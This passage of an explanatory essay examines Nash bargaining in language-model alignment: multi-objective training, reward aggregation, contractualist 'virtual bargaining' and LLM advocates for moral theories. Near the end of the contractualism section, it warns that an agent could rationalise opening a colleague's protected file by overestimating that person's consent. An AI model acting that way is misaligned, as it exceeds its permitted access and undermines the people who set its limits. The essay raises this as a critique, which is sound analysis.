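| 10 and 10 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| 12 and 8 | 7 and 3 | 6.6 and 3.4 |
| 14 and 6 | 9 and 1 | 8 and 2 |

All these results are efficient, but bargaining at each step preserves all of the second objective's initial advantage, while a single bargain removes part of it. For a language model, the starting point is whatever earlier training happened to produce.

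The losses in this example are convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate valleys, and Navon and colleagues prove that their method reaches the Pareto frontier for such losses. A language model's losses are not convex. For non-convex losses, they prove only that the method approaches a point where no small change would improve every objective, so a different model may still be much better on all of them.

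Bargaining one step at a time also rules out trades over time. Suppose a model must first write longer answers to learn a better way of solving problems, and can then learn to shorten them. Accuracy and conciseness might both end up higher, but conciseness would fall at first, so the rule would reject the necessary steps. Jenny had the same difficulty when she bargained over the killing and the donation separately.

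Finally, Nash-MTL does not account for how much an objective can still improve. In Lu and Jiang's safety experiment, the harmlessness score was already 0.999 before training. An objective this close to its maximum has a very small gradient, which may be mostly noise, but Nash-MTL would scale it up until it had as much influence as the others.

### Combining rewards for each response

A developer can also apply a bargaining formula to the rewards themselves. *Projection Optimization* (2025) combines several rewards with a weighted p-norm, a family of averages in which the number p determines how strongly low scores count. At p = 1 it is an ordinary weighted average, as in MEC. As p approaches 0 it becomes the weighted Nash product with the disagreement point at zero, and at p = −∞ only the lowest reward counts. If the developer first rescales each reward to run from its disagreement value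 to its ideal value, using p = −∞ maximizes the smallest fraction of its possible gain that any reward achieves, similar to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

The choice of p can determine which response training favors. In this example, the two rewards have equal weights, and the Nash column gives the square root of their product.

| Response | Rewards | Average (p = 1) | Nash (p near 0) | Lowest reward (p = −∞) |
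|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 and 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.70 and 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Scoring each response separately can give a different result from bargaining over the model's average behavior. Suppose a model gives half its users answers with rewards (1, 0) on two objectives and the other half answers with rewards (0, 1). The average rewards are 0.5 and 0.5, with a product of 0.25, but each answer has a product of 0. Scoring answers separately therefore avoids counting a random mix of two extreme answers as a compromise. That seems right for an assistant, since a user who gets a useless answer isn't helped by a good answer given to someone else.

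*Beyond Compromise* (2026) also trains a language model on several preferences. It estimates how each token affects each preference separately, then combines the estimates through a game-theoretic negotiation.

Other uses of Nash's formula in language models don't involve rival goals. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to divide a single reward among the sentences of a response. The method replaces each sentence with variants, measures how the reward changes, and solves for weights that meet the same condition as in Nash-MTL. Chen, Zhu and colleagues say that another rule with similar mathematical properties would work as well. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to models built from many specialized modules, and treats the modules as parties bargaining over changes to a shared module.

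Nash learning from human feedback has a similar name to Nash bargaining but does not involve bargaining. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) explains that the method looks for the equilibrium of a two-player game based on which of two responses people prefer. One player's gain in this game is the other's loss, so the players have no joint gain to divide.

### Simulating an agreement between people

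A trained model can also reason about a bargain when it has to decide what to do. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* starts from contractualism, the view that people should act on terms that everyone affected could agree to. One way it defines the ideal agreement is by the Nash product of those people's gains over what each would get without cooperating. The parties are people rather than candidate goals, so the method addresses conflicts of interest and not an agent's uncertainty about which moral theory is correct, which might include doubt about contractualism itself.

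Real negotiations are slow, and an AI system can't hold one before every action. The paper proposes that it use the least demanding substitute that is adequate. It might simulate a negotiation, which the paper calls virtual bargaining, or ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way. In familiar cases it might apply a rule or a set of weights from an earlier agreement. Suppose a town bans noise after 10 p.m., but everyone within earshot of a New Year's party has agreed to the party. The ban is a rough substitute for an agreement between neighbors, and these neighbors have actually reached one, so a system that understood this could make an exception.

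In the paper's formula, the system chooses the method with the highest expected value of

(product of everyone's gains) − (cost of the method)

Subtracting a cost from the Nash product brings back the problem of units, which Nash's rule avoids. Suppose a simple rule costs nothing and gives two people gains of 2 each, for a product of 4. A simulated negotiation costs 6 and gives them gains of 3 each, for a product of 9. After subtracting costs, the rule scores 4 and the simulation scores 3. If we multiply the second person's utility scale by 10, the products become 40 and 90, and the simulation scores higher, by 84 to 40, even though nothing about the people or the situation has changed. The formula needs a way to compare the cost with the gains, and the Nash product doesn't supply one.

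The researchers tested the idea by giving four language models moral problems with four different prompts. The main set had 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file when the colleague who owns it can't be reached. Following the usual rule was the right answer in the easy half, while in the hard half, breaking it would benefit everyone involved, including the person the rule protected.

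| Prompt | Accuracy | Length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Just answer | Fairly high, but lower on hard cases | Shortest |
| Find and apply the relevant rule | Nearly perfect on easy cases, low on hard ones | Short |
| Simulate a negotiation | Nearly perfect on both | Longest |
| Decide first whether to use a rule or a negotiation | High on both | In between |

The last prompt helped the smallest model, o4-mini, the most. The experiment shows that models can follow these instructions and that the prompt alone can change a model's answer in hard cases. It is weaker evidence that simulated bargaining leads to morally better decisions, because the researchers decided the correct answers by asking what the affected people would agree to, which favors a prompt that asks the model the same question.

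The test also depended on the model correctly guessing what absent people would accept. In the protected file case, the colleague hasn't consented, and the agent judging whether they would is also trying to finish its task. A model that overestimates what other people would agree to could use virtual bargaining to justify breaking almost any rule.

### Language models as advocates for moral theories

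Language models can represent moral theories in bargaining. For example, Zohny ran debates about allocating scarce ventilators, and the outcome depended on which personas took part. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, the agent with an ethical framework looked up texts on it and used them to argue its case during three rounds of negotiation about hospital patients.

An advocate's negotiating skill could distort the result further. Suppose two theories with equal credence should each get half of a budget. If one theory's advocate negotiates better and gets 60%, the effect is the same as raising the agent's credence in that theory from 50% to 60%, although the agent has learned nothing about ethics. Wording could have a similar effect, since one advocate's prompt might describe its theory more persuasively than the other's. Researchers could test for both by having the models swap sides and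 by rewriting the prompts. If either change alters how much each theory gets, the settlement doesn't accurately reflect the agent's credences.

Using the same model for every advocate would remove differences in general ability, but the model might still argue better for some theories than for others. A designer could avoid this by having the models only estimate how good each option is under each theory, then calculating the bargain with a formula. Errors in those estimates would still affect how the gains are divided, but skill at arguing would not.

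A simpler approach is to have a single model choose a rule for handling its uncertainty. A prompt in *MET* (2026), a work on moral reasoning in several languages, offers five rules, none of which is bargaining. The model can commit to the most defensible framework, compare several frameworks without reducing them to one scale, follow the most probable theory, maximise expected value, or choose the least harmful outcome. In the earlier example with options A (1, 0), B (0.7, 0.7) and C (0, 1), a model with 80% credence in Theory 1 would choose A if it maximised expected value, but B if it avoided the worst outcome. A model that picks its own rule can therefore change its decision without changing its credences.

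Developers can instead write the principles down and train the model to follow them. In Constitutional AI, as *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* describes it, a model criticizes and revises its own answers using a written constitution, and developers then train it on the revisions. In deliberative alignment, developers train the model to reason about written policies before it answers. Either method could teach a model to use MEC, a bargaining formula or no formula, depending on the document's instructions for conflicts between moral theories.
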